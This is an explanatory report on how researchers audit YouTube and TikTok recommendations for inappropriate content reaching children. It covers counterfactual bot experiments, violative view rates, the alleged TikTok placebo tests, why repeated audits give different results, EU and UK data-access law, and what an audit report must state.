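Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an "existence proof". The model shows that a simple recommender can produce both findings, but they tested only one set of parameters and did not try to reproduce YouTube. The result also does not depend on how extreme a video is, and they expect the same pattern for harmless niche subjects such as Japanese carpentry.

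### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested the real YouTube by replaying people's viewing histories. The histories came from 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen tracked between October 2021 and December 2022. The team selected 125 histories of 120 videos each. In 32, the news was almost all centrist, and in the other 93 it leaned far-right. The team oversampled the far-right-leaning histories because they made up only about 1% of the total.

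For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. They then separated for another 60 videos:

- The control bot kept watching what the real person had watched.
- Another bot took the "up next" recommendation every time.
- Another picked at random from the top 30 recommendations beside the video.
- The last picked at random from the top 15 on the home page.

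The team gave each video a partisanship score based on its channel and calculated

preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the bot's videos.

Because the bots had identical histories when they separated, this difference shows what changes when someone stops choosing for themselves and follows the recommendations. A positive difference means the person's own choices were more partisan.

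The difference was small for centrist viewers but large for heavy viewers of far-right videos. For the heavy viewers, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with much more moderate videos than the person had watched. Each additional far-right video in the first 60 increased the difference by 0.002 to 0.003 on the partisanship scale, so twenty more would increase it by 0.04 to 0.06, or half to three quarters of a standard deviation.

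Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect. This fairly describes their comparison, but it is less certain that these people would have watched the same videos if YouTube had never recommended anything. The histories that the control bots replayed probably included videos people had found through recommendations, so the measured "preference" may partly reflect YouTube's earlier influence.

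In a second experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to a centrist person's videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the list beside the video within 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90. If children's recommendations behave similarly, a parent who replaces disturbing videos with better ones may still see disturbing ones on the home page weeks later. Clearing the watch history should be faster. When the team cleared it to reset accounts between experiments, the first recommendations afterwards showed no sign of the earlier topics.

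The experiments took place in early 2023, after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce borderline content. The toddler walks sampled an older system. The bots also watched at faster than normal speed, and the panel left out phones and tablets, which many small children use.

### Why small children may be different

The argument from preferences assumes that viewers can tell before they click whether they will like a video. Elsagate videos had innocent thumbnails and familiar characters. If a two-year-old can't tell a fake *Peppa Pig* video from a real one, both appeal equally, and choosing by preference offers no protection. A child who loves *Peppa Pig* may even be more likely to click on the fake than a program that clicks at random. Many Elsagate videos also had hundreds of thousands of views, so they weren't a niche taste in the model's sense.

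The objection is stronger for older children, who can read titles and recognise a horror thumbnail. Some will avoid the video, while others will click on it because it looks scary.

The objection doesn't apply to a child who leaves autoplay on and makes no choices. In a reply to the UK regulator Ofcom, YouTube says that autoplay is off by default for users it knows are children or teenagers. That setting doesn't protect a toddler using a parent's phone and account. In the political experiment, the "up next" video seemed more moderate than a random choice from the same list. If the same is true of cartoons, which the experiment did not cover, random walks overstate the risk from autoplay.

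Small children also like to watch the same video again. If five of the ten videos in a session are favourites that the child's parents know are harmless, and each new video carries a 0.35% risk, the chance of exposure falls from 3.4% to 1.7%. But if one of the favourites is disturbing, the child may see it dozens of times, whereas each session counts only once towards the exposure probability.

### What young children watch

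Viewing histories show what happened when real children, siblings and parents chose the videos. *Young Kids' YouTube Viewing Dominated by Consumerism, Ads* (Mostafavi) describes a spring 2020 study by C.S. Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families. The study covered more than 1,600 videos that children aged 8 and under in 183 families had watched on ordinary YouTube.

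| Content | Share of videos watched |
|---|---|
| Not age-appropriate | 27% |
| At least mild physical violence | 30% |
| Bullying, meanness, pranks or similar behaviour | 20% |
| Mild or moderate sexual content | about 6% |

The classifier flagged about 0.2% of the videos in the toddler walks, and correcting for the unsuitable videos it missed raises the estimate to roughly 2%. These children therefore watched unsuitable videos far more often than the random program did, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the amplification paradox.

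Different definitions explain some of the gap. The Michigan researchers counted *Fortnite* videos as violent, while most of these videos would probably have counted as appropriate in the toddler study. Histories also include videos that children searched for or that someone else put on, so the 27% does not measure what recommendations cause.

The choice of searches may matter more than the rule for clicking, so a program that starts from children's usual searches and clicks at random may match their real viewing better than one that clicks realistically but starts from the wrong searches. When Radesky and colleagues started from searches popular with school-age children and clicked at random, 40.6% of the recommended thumbnails showed at least mild violence, peril or pranks. In the viewing histories, the two most similar categories applied to 30% and 20% of the videos, so between 30% and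 50% of the videos fell into at least one. These results are surprisingly close, although the ages, years and coding rules differ and thumbnails are not whole videos.

The viewing histories included those of 47 children under three, whose parents copied links to the ten most recent videos in the child's YouTube history. Researchers checked 414 videos for physical violence and found it in 111 (27%), more than half of which were gaming videos. After adjustment for family characteristics, the share of violent videos was 27 percentage points higher for children under one than for two-year-olds.

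A baby is unlikely to have chosen *Fortnite* videos. Someone else in the family probably chose many of these videos or watched them on the same account, although having siblings did not explain the difference. A model of a baby's preferences would not have predicted this history, so an audit of videos shown to babies has to simulate the whole household's viewing.

Only 20 of the 470 links for the children under three were duplicates, which suggests less rewatching than parents would expect from experience. But parents may have skipped repeats when copying the links. They may also have left out videos that embarrassed them, which would make the percentages too low.

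A random walk does not account for parents interrupting a session. Most parents in the full survey said they watched with their child sometimes or often, but about a tenth said some videos in the history had surprised them. Use of formal parental controls may be rare. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) cites a court filing alleging that fewer than 0.33% of Snap's teenage users were enrolled in its parental-control tool. YouTube lists supervised accounts among its protections in its 2025 risk assessment for the European Union but does not report how many families use them.

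### YouTube's violative view rate

Platforms can measure what real viewers watch without simulating anyone. YouTube publishes a violative view rate, its estimate of the share of views that go to videos it should have removed for breaking its rules. Reviewers check the videos from a sample of views, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* put the rate at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, over 70% lower than three years earlier.

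The violative view rate is close to the 0.19% of videos that the classifier flagged in the toddler walks, but the two measure different things. The rate covers viewers of all ages and counts only views of videos that break YouTube's rules. YouTube says it can restrict a video that breaks no rules to adults, so a six-year-old's view of such a video on a parent's account doesn't count as a violation. The rate also leaves out spam and livestreams, and its margin of error doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes.

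Changes in the rules also affect the rate. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, and the rate rose slightly as a result. Such a rise doesn't mean that viewers are seeing worse videos.

Even videos that do break the rules can make up a small share of views but appear in a much larger share of children's sessions. If violations were spread evenly, a rate of 0.17% per view would give a ten-video session a 1.7% chance of including one, and a child who watched 1,000 videos an 82% chance of seeing at least one.

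The rate among children could also be higher than the average, because children account for only some of the views. Suppose they account for 5%. If every violating view were a child's, violations would make up 0.17% / 5%, or 3.4%, of children's views, and about 29% of their ten-video sessions would contain at least one. The real figure must be far lower, since adults watch violating videos too, but the published rate isn't enough to work out how much lower. YouTube could settle this by publishing a separate rate for children's accounts and counting videos that are allowed on the site but unsuitable for children.

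A single viewer can be even further from the average. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes TikTok's internal review of the account of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. In his last two weeks he viewed more than 7,500 videos. Of these, 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggles, and 10%, or more than 50 a day, broke TikTok's rules against normalising suicide or self-harm. A company's records can therefore reveal an extreme case that a platform-wide average would hide. But TikTok examined this account because of his death, so it does not show how common such feeds are.

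### Experiments on real users

The teenager was in the control group of an experiment. TikTok had changed its algorithm to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld the change from some users. According to *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026), the test began in 2021 and covered 10% of US users, about 15 million people.

A randomized test avoids the problem of unrealistic simulated viewers because the people in both groups make their own choices. Since they are assigned at random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance is an effect of the feature. The test would also be large enough for TikTok to study rare harms. A harm that affected one user in 10,000 would affect about 1,500 people in a control group of 15 million.

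The most important result for children's safety would be the number of harmful videos that minors saw in each group. According to the news reports, the test was meant to show whether the change reduced the time people spent on TikTok. TikTok has confirmed in a court filing that some users may keep the original version during its tests, but it denies that this makes the platform less safe for them.

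New York's lawsuit against TikTok describes another set of experiments. Novak Jones (2026) reports in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* that the state alleges TikTok gave thousands of users, including minors, a version of its "Algo Refresh" tool that did nothing in 2023. The tool was supposed to reset a user's recommendations. TikTok allegedly compared time spent on the site and advertising revenue between these users and those who got the working version. The company has broadly denied New York's allegations and says it regularly tests new features.

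A placebo group can show whether a reset changes what people see, beyond any effect of believing they have reset their feed. But some of these users were children trying to get away from unwanted or harmful videos. According to the lawsuit, a TikTok product manager objected at the time that a placebo conflicted with the tool's purpose of giving people transparency and control.

Companies could publish safety results from such tests without revealing anyone's history. Chapman and Steinberg found that YouTube's EU risk assessment lists break reminders, bedtime reminders and recommendation safeguards, but gives no results showing whether they reduce risk. Internal messages suggest that YouTube had not evaluated whether its screen-time reminders help people manage their use.

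### Making simulated viewers more like children

Outside auditors could replace random clicking with a rule based on children's recorded choices. With their families' consent, children would use YouTube while software recorded every list of recommendations and which video, if any, they picked from it. A watch history isn't enough, because it leaves out the videos they saw and ignored.

The auditor would use these records to estimate a weight for each kind of video, based on features such as its position in the list, its characters and whether the child had seen it before. In a list of ten, the chance of choosing video *j* is then

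wⱼ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀).

The preference-driven viewers in the amplification paradox choose this way, but here the weights would come from children's behaviour. Suppose three of ten thumbnails show Elsa, one of those three videos is inappropriate, and a child is four times as likely to pick an Elsa video as any other. The chance of picking the inappropriate one is 4 / (3 × 4 + 7), or 21%, compared with 10% for a program that picks at random. The rule should also include the chance that the child stops watching or a parent steps in.

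Learning how children respond to inappropriate thumbnails would take a lot of data, because such thumbnails are rare and researchers can't ethically add more. If 0.35% of recommendations are inappropriate, about 3.5% of ten-video lists contain one. Recording 100 choices from each of 200 children would give about 700 such lists. Random clicking would pick the inappropriate video about 70 times, with a margin of error of about ±16. An auditor could therefore detect whether children chose these videos half or twice as often as random clicking would, but not whether they chose them 10% more often.

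Counterfactual bots could also replay viewing histories from consenting families. Several bots would first watch the same videos from one child's history. One would then continue with the videos the child watched next, while the others would use autoplay, random clicking or the fitted rule. Comparing the fitted rule with random clicking would show how much children's choices matter.

The accounts would need the child's age and parental settings. YouTube says, for example, that for teenagers it limits repeated recommendations of videos that idealise certain body types. This limit might not apply if a child's viewing history were replayed on an adult's account.

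If children's choices halved a 3.5% exposure probability, an auditor would need about 1,300 independent sessions for each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is four times as many as Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran for each of theirs. Families who volunteer may also supervise their children more closely than most. Auditors could partly make up for this by including more histories that already contain disturbing videos, as the political experiment did with far-right ones, and then weighting the results by how common such histories are among children.

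## Can an audit be repeated, and how long do its findings hold?

An audit can show whether a platform is becoming safer only if someone can repeat it. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier audits of how TikTok's feed adapts to a viewer. This took about nine person-months, and several results differed from the original findings.

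### Repeating the TikTok audits

The team started from three published audits, one of which had run more than three and a half years earlier. Its code lacked essential parts, such as the description of the database, and the link to another audit's code no longer worked. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch each video. In some tests, accounts had watched videos that matched their supposed interests for less time than other videos, which would have given TikTok the wrong signal. One audit used accounts built around a sports event that was long over.

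Mosnar and colleagues therefore rebuilt the audit and ran it in January and February 2025. Each test ran two new accounts at the same time. Both scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, which were spaced about a day apart. One account served as a control, and the other differed from it in one respect, such as its country, how long it watched certain videos, or whether it liked videos or followed their creators.

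In one test, the two accounts behaved identically but their feeds were only 10% similar, compared with 35% in the earlier study. Similarity here is the average share of hashtags in common across all pairs of videos, with one video from each feed. Two identical feeds would score only about 20%, because videos within a single account's feed were only about 20% similar to each other. The fall from 35% is also uncertain, because the same paper reports 25% to 38% for the control accounts in its location tests, which also behaved identically.

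Some conclusions depended on how the team measured similarity, and the same data could support calling the effect of location overwhelming or moderate. Measured by the share of hashtags in common, most accounts in other countries were only about a tenth as similar to the US accounts as the US accounts were to each other. When the team counted any two videos with one matching hashtag as similar, the gap was smaller, with similarity to the US accounts at about 65%, compared with 80–90% among the US accounts themselves.

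The earlier audits had found that following a video's maker changed the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues concluded that watch time now had the strongest effect. Accounts that watched certain videos for longer ended up with feeds 1 to 2 percentage points less similar to their controls' feeds, while accounts that liked videos or followed their makers did not.

This ranking is doubtful, because TikTok may never have registered the likes and follows. The team requested a copy of the data TikTok held on its accounts, as European data protection law allows. The watch histories were almost exactly right, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through TikTok's website. If TikTok ignored the likes, the accounts that made them were in effect extra controls. One of these became 9 points more similar to its control during the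 test, so chance alone might produce larger changes than those credited to watch time.

Other evidence makes it credible that watch time has some effect. As an account watched videos on its chosen subjects, such videos became steadily more common, especially when it played each one four times. An earlier audit had found that watching beyond 75% of a video's length had little extra effect. The difference between these findings matters for toddlers, who may replay the same video many times.

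TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the test and 15 more afterwards, out of about 42, judging by the list of tests. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that Mosnar and colleagues could not run the audit there. They suspect the bans were caused by their proxy servers, which make an account appear to be in another country, because some of the servers were not where the provider claimed.

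About 36% of the videos matched an account's assigned interests, which was still within the 30–50% range found in one original audit. When the team repeated several of its own tests with new accounts soon afterwards, it found no significant differences. The method can therefore give stable results over a few weeks, even if they no longer hold three years later.

### A YouTube audit after two years

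Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, had better material to start from. In March 2021 they repeated part of Hussein and colleagues' mid-2019 audit of conspiracy videos, reusing its topics, some of its search terms, and the videos its test accounts had watched. They also relabelled those videos, and their labels agreed with the originals at κ = 0.69, which suggests that the two teams were measuring roughly the same thing.

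The scores run from −1, if every video debunks a conspiracy theory, to 1, if every video promotes one. After the accounts had watched conspiracy videos, their recommendations averaged −0.04, compared with −0.07 in 2019. The difference was not significant, although YouTube had promised improvements in the meantime.

Some topics changed in opposite directions, which the average does not show. Recommendations about vaccines worsened from −0.28 to 0, while those about the moon landing improved from −0.08 to −0.32. An audit of either topic alone would have been misleading about YouTube as a whole, and an audit that used only *Peppa Pig* searches could be misleading in the same way.

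Tomlein and colleagues suspect that new videos caused most of the changes. Covid-19 had changed what people uploaded about vaccines. Lana Del Rey had released a song with "chemtrails" in its title, so searches for the conspiracy theory about aircraft trails also returned results about the song. New uploads like these can make search results safer without YouTube doing anything.

### Why a repeated audit gives a different result

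Besides new videos, a platform may have changed its algorithm, its moderation or its interface, or it may have recognised the test accounts as bots. Each leaves different evidence:

| What changed | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| The videos available | Many of the new recommendations lead to recent uploads |
| The algorithm | The same seeds lead to different videos, although the old ones are still available |
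| Moderation | Old links no longer work, or work only for adults |
| The interface | Saved pages show different buttons, more adverts or a different layout |
| Treatment of the account | The platform's record omits the account's actions, or accounts run by hand get different results |

The first three require stored lists of recommendations. Suppose two rounds of an audit each collect 10,000 recommendations from the same seeds, and the number of inappropriate ones falls from 200 to 120. Of the original 200, 90 led to videos that are now offline and 60 to videos that are still available but no longer recommended from those seeds. The other 50 remain, and 70 new inappropriate recommendations lead to new uploads. The totals show an apparent improvement of 40%, but 150 of the original inappropriate recommendations have disappeared, and new ones have replaced almost half of them.

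Even this breakdown needs care, because both uploaders and platforms delete videos, and newer videos can displace an old one from a list. Platforms' reports may help to date a deliberate change. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe a searchable library of the risk assessments and audits that large platforms must publish in the EU.

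Storing only links is not enough, because some videos become unavailable before they can be labelled. Xue and colleagues downloaded their short videos about five months after the test accounts had received them. By then, 1% of those from TikTok, 7% of those from YouTube and 11% of those from Instagram were unavailable. If harmful videos disappear faster than others, labelling only the videos that remain makes a feed look safer than it was. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) has a similar problem. It compared what test accounts received on TikTok by November 2024 with what the platform's research interface returned from March 2025, so a video missing from the interface's results might have been deleted in between.

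Using the same seeds in every audit keeps a change in the researchers' choices from being mistaken for a change in the platform. But children's interests change, and a platform that knows the seeds could clean up only the results for those seeds. Meßmer and Degeling give the example of a platform that bans certain self-harm hashtags. A repeat audit that searches for those hashtags will find less self-harm content, even if users have switched to other hashtags. Auditors can reduce both problems by adding a second set of current searches each time and keeping some seeds private until the next round.

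Running control accounts at the same time helps auditors tell whom a change affects. If the harm rate falls by four percentage points on accounts registered as 13-year-olds and by the same amount on adults' accounts, the platform has probably changed for everyone. If only the 13-year-olds' rate falls, the change is probably specific to minors. Each group needs several accounts, because identical accounts can get very different feeds.

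Changes to the interface can alter the share of harmful videos that an audit reports. Mosnar and colleagues found that about one in four items in the TikTok feed was an advert and one in 20 was a livestream, far more than in the earlier audits. If a feed of 200 items contains 10 harmful videos and 50 adverts, the harmful share is 5% when the auditor counts the adverts and 6.7% when the auditor leaves them out.

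Adverts can also be inappropriate. *Did your child get disturbed by an inappropriate advertisement on YouTube?* (2022) found at least one inappropriate advert on 26.9% of 24,600 videos that were otherwise safe for young children. If every viewing carried that risk, about 96% of ten-video sessions would include one. Whether an audit counts adverts could therefore affect its result more than any change in the recommendations.

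Being treated as a bot is the hardest cause to detect, because a platform may limit an account without banning it. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), an audit of the Chinese short-video apps Douyin and Kwai, warns that simulated teenagers' sparse histories may make them easier to recognise as bots and bias the videos they receive. The record a platform supplies on request shows which actions it registered, but probably not whether it suspected a bot. Auditors can get some evidence of such suspicion by having people run a few matching accounts by hand on ordinary phones.

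### The toddler figure today

No one appears to have directly repeated the 2018–2019 toddler walks. Papadamou's 2021 thesis describes the original simulation again. Bredius (2025), in a thesis at Delft University of Technology, did not repeat the walks but reports that inappropriate videos still appear in search results and next-video recommendations, sometimes at the top of the list.

The 3.5% figure is therefore historical. In July 2019, two months after the toddler team's last dated check of its videos, YouTube changed its algorithm to promote more family-friendly videos, according to techyes' *YouTube’s recent algorithm change*, which cites Bloomberg. Shorts and AI-generated cartoons have arrived since. These changes could have raised or lowered the figure, and nobody has measured their combined effect.

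An audit's data can also be several years old by the time the audit is published. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examines YouTube's recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign.

To repeat the toddler walks, a new team would need the original search terms and saved copies of the videos from those walks, or at least their titles and thumbnails. A modern labeller would probably catch videos that the 2019 classifier missed, so the percentage could rise even if YouTube had become safer. To make the results comparable, the team would have to run its labeller on the original walks too.

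The size of the original sample also limits what a repeat audit can detect. The 1.3% for ordinary cartoon searches comes from 8,300 walks, which provide about as much information as 1,400 independent walks if ρ is 0.05. A new team using different search terms would have only about a 57% chance of detecting that the risk had halved, even with an unlimited number of new walks. Reusing the same 83 terms should help, because lasting differences between terms would cancel out in the comparison.

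### What the law gives auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms that at least 10% of the EU population visit each month. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors, and undergo independent audits. They must also offer a recommender option that does not rely on profiling. Auditors could study the effect of viewing histories by giving two accounts the same history and switching profiling off on one.

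Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers access to publicly available data and also lets vetted researchers apply for internal data. The detailed rules for internal data are in a supplementary law that the Commission published in July 2025 and that took effect on 29 October 2025. European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) summarises this law.

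A platform could supply internal data on a random sample of children's sessions, including the videos it recommended and the ones each child watched. Researchers could then calculate, without simulating sessions, the exposure probability and the share of children exposed. They would need the individual session records because totals alone would not show how many children were exposed.

Researchers may not get such detail. The law does not define "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms use this gap to narrow the term to aggregated, predefined datasets. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), written by researchers who took part in policy discussions on the new rules, also reports significant practical barriers.

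The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors call for children's accounts to have the highest levels of privacy, safety and security by default, a standard auditors can test. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) proposes comparing accounts for users aged 14–17 with otherwise identical accounts for users aged 18–25, for up to an hour a day over, say, 20 days. Its example concerns personalised advertising, but auditors could also use the same accounts to record inappropriate videos. Such tests take a lot of work. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which examined advertising to minors on TikTok, covered four topics in one location for ten days, and people had to monitor the accounts continuously.

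Since July 2025, platforms in the UK have had legal duties to protect children from harmful material, and the regulator Ofcom publishes codes of practice on how to comply. Auditors can use these codes as a standard, but the codes give them no right to data. In September 2026, an expert taskforce concluded that researchers in the UK still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Researchers have also lost some of the access they had, as X withdrew its free interface for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

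### How regulators use this kind of evidence

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok had failed to stop its feed from drawing users into "rabbit holes" about sadness, self-harm and body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials knew of no earlier enforcement action of this kind anywhere. The Commission says the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. Campaign groups have tested for this with accounts that simulate an interest, but it is unclear whether the Commission ran such accounts itself. TikTok can still contest the findings.

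According to Sarah K (2026), in the CCDH blog post *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, the Commission called Meta's risk assessment of under-13s on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered external evidence. A platform could find it harder to leave a well-documented audit out of its next risk assessment.

Ofcom relies more on real children. Its *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) combines surveys with passive measurement of children's internet use, from before and after the new duties took effect. According to BOL News' *UK regulator claims TikTok, YouTube remain unsafe for children*, 35% of children aged 11 to 17 said they had met harmful material while scrolling, and exposure had fallen little overall. The article also gives figures of 53% for TikTok and 36% for YouTube, presumably as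 shares of the children who had seen something harmful, since a single platform cannot account for more children than the total. Unlike test accounts, surveys count children directly, but they depend on what children notice and remember.

In July 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into TikTok's protection of children, particularly its age checks. *TikTok’s child safety measures* (2026) reports that Ofcom doubts the effectiveness of age inference, which estimates a user's age from their behaviour. If TikTok relies on age inference, an auditor's account that declares an age of 13 but scrolls like an adult may not receive the protections that a real 13-year-old would.

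New laws can also interrupt a series of audits. In June 2026, the UK government announced restrictions on social media for under-16s (Ofcom, 2026). If platforms there stop accepting new accounts with a declared age of 13, auditors will not be able to repeat the existing tests in the same form.

### Posing as a child

Most platforms' terms forbid fake accounts. Mosnar and colleagues argue that Article 40 permits researchers to break those terms when they study systemic risks. Their reading of the law seems weaker for the many accounts they placed in the United States, because the Act concerns risks in the EU.

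Test accounts spare real children from watching harmful videos, but their views and likes may help promote videos to other people. Tomlein and colleagues used only videos with at least 1,000 views, told labellers to watch each one online no more than once or twice, and cleared the accounts' histories. Mosnar and colleagues kept the number of accounts small and undid whatever actions they could.

An account that poses as a child may also attract messages from adults, or from children who believe it belongs to someone their age. Auditors can avoid most of these messages by keeping accounts private and never messaging or following anyone. They should decide in advance how to report illegal videos and adults who try to make contact. If the recorded videos show real children, auditors can publish the labels and restrict access to the footage.

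The people who label the videos also need protection. Tomlein and colleagues scheduled breaks and surveyed their labellers' tendency to believe conspiracy theories. When the videos are about self-harm, labellers are probably in more danger of distress than of believing what they watch.

### What an audit report must state

EU law already sets minimum contents for the official audits of large platforms. These include the period covered, the elements audited, the method, the main findings and the auditors' interests, as Meßmer and Degeling explain. To repeat a test of children's recommendations, another team would need more detail:

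| Part of the audit | What to state |
|---|---|
| Setting | Dates, country, language, device, and whether the accounts used the app or the website |
| Accounts | Number, declared ages, parental settings, viewing histories, bans, and what the platform's own records show |
| Seeds | Every search term and starting video, how the team chose them, and the results for each |
| Choice rule | How the program picked videos, how long it watched, when it stopped, and what it did with adverts and livestreams |
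| Recommendations | The full lists in order, including videos nobody opened, with upload dates |
| Labels | The written definition, agreement between labellers, and the classifier's error rates on a random sample |
| Calculation | The code, the exact formula, the treatment of unfinished sessions, and the allowance for clustering |

Some recent audits report some of the details needed to repeat them. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* specifies that its program watched a random news video for five minutes, give or take 10%, then let autoplay choose the next four without clicking anything. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes how the team set and checked each account's location, and includes the instructions given to the language model that predicted how a user would react to each video.

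If a language model chooses the videos, the report should also name its exact version and include its decisions. The provider may withdraw the model before anyone repeats the audit, and a newer one may choose different videos. Before publishing, the team could ask a colleague who had no part in the work to run ten sessions using only the report, then add any details the colleague had to ask for.
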